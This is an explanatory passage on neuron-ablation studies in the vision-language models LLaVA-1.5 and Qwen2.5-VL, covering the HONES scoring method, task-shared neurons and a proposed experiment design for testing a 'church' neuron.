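The weights wₕ are larger for more important heads and add up to 1. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.9 normally, 0.3 when the first head is disrupted and 1.0 when the second is disrupted. The increase counts as zero, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the neuron's score for that example is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. A neuron whose contribution stays the same when heads are disrupted scores zero, however large that contribution is.

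Wang and colleagues applied this to four tasks on the same 12,000 photographs: answering questions, transcribing text, writing captions and deciding whether a caption fits. The neurons it found mattered more than those found by activity alone. Switching off the 1% of neurons that fired most often lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions by 11.3% of its original value, less than half the fall that HONES produced. (The published results for transcription can't settle the comparison between activity-based methods, because three of them have exactly the same figures in both models, which looks like a copying error.)

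The researchers then grouped the neurons by the tasks for which they ranked in the top 1%. Most ranked there for only one task. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy on questions when they switched off each group.

| Neurons switched off | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Questions and caption matching | 10.7% | 26.0% |
| All four tasks | 1.4% | 4.1% |
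| Random neurons, as many as in the second row | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The groups differ in size, and the random control matches only one of them, so the table doesn't show which neurons matter most individually. Still, removing the neurons shared by all four tasks has only a small effect, even though removing a handful of units can make the same LLaVA model collapse. HONES would probably miss those units, because their output is constant and doesn't shrink when a head fails.

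That explanation doesn't account for every result. Wang and colleagues also switched off the 1% of LLaVA's neurons with the highest average activity, which should have included the units behind the massive activations, and accuracy on questions fell by only 6.8%. They define a neuron's activation at the last position of the input, while massive activations occur mainly at the first. If they switched neurons off only at the last position, the massive activations would have remained.

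Among the groups of neurons shared between tasks, the one whose removal hurt captions most was also used for answering questions and transcription. Switching it off lowered LLaVA's caption score by 14.3%. When the researchers covered the lettering in the photographs as a control, the drop shrank to 4.4%, while the drop from switching off neurons shared only by captions and questions grew from 5.0% to 11.0%. Qwen2.5-VL showed the same shift. The first group's contribution to captions therefore depends heavily on text in the picture, which removing neurons would not have shown if the researchers had tested only the original photographs.

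### Answers that need no picture

Wang and colleagues also checked which words the model's feed-forward layers supported less after a group of neurons was ablated. They compared each layer's output with the vocabulary before and after the ablation. In their question-answering example, the neurons specific to that task mainly strengthened general candidate answers of the right category, while the neurons shared with caption matching strengthened more specific words for what was in the picture.

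The examples from other tasks follow the same pattern. In caption matching, the task-specific neurons raised "Yes", "True" and "Match", and the shared ones raised "trains" and "tracks". For a caption of a harbour scene, the task-specific neurons raised words such as "The" and "main", and the shared ones raised "boats", "dock" and "lake".

This supports a version of the output-word hypothesis for some neurons. A neuron that makes "cat", "dog" and "horse" all more likely as answers helps with a question such as "What kind of animal is this?" even if it gets nothing from the picture, so removing it lowers accuracy on visual questions. HONES doesn't exclude such neurons, because attention heads also carry the words of the question, and a neuron that depends on those words will lose part of its contribution when the heads fail.

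The evidence is thin, with one selected example per task and only the five most affected words in each. Asking the same question about a blank image would be a stronger test. If the neurons still made animal names more likely by the same amount, they would be responding to the question.

### Ablation results for a church neuron

The table gives the results each hypothesis predicts for switching off a single candidate neuron in a decoder. "Worse" means the correct answer becomes less probable. The pictures contain no lettering except where noted.

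| Question, with the neuron off | Concept: church | Context: European village | Written word "church" | Output word "church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church in a desert: "What building is this?" | worse | no change | no change | worse |
| Church in a desert: "Do people worship here?" | worse | no change | no change | no change |
| Village square, no church: "What kind of place is this?" | no change | worse | no change | no change |
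| Notice reading "church": "Is this about a religious building?" | worse if the concept extends to its name | no change | worse | no change |
| No picture: "What do Christians call the building where they worship?" | worse if the concept extends to text | no change | no change | worse |
| Dog on a beach: "What animal is this?" | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The second question separates the concept from the output word, because LLaVA has to recognize the church but say "yes" instead of "church". The last question checks for general damage. If LLaVA can no longer name the dog, the other rows are weak evidence about what the removed neurons do.

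A "no change" is evidence only if removing the same neuron makes another answer worse. Otherwise, redundancy could explain the whole column. Removing more neurons at once reduces this problem but makes any effect harder to attribute. For example, of the three neurons that contributed most to "church" in LLaVA, one is fairly specific and the other two respond to broader religious subjects. Removing all three might well make the answers about the desert church worse, but it wouldn't show which neuron was responsible.

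One way to avoid this problem is to switch off the whole group and then turn the neurons back on one at a time. If a single neuron restores the answer about worship in the desert church but not the answer about the village square, the result would favour the concept hypothesis for that neuron, even if switching it off alone had changed nothing.
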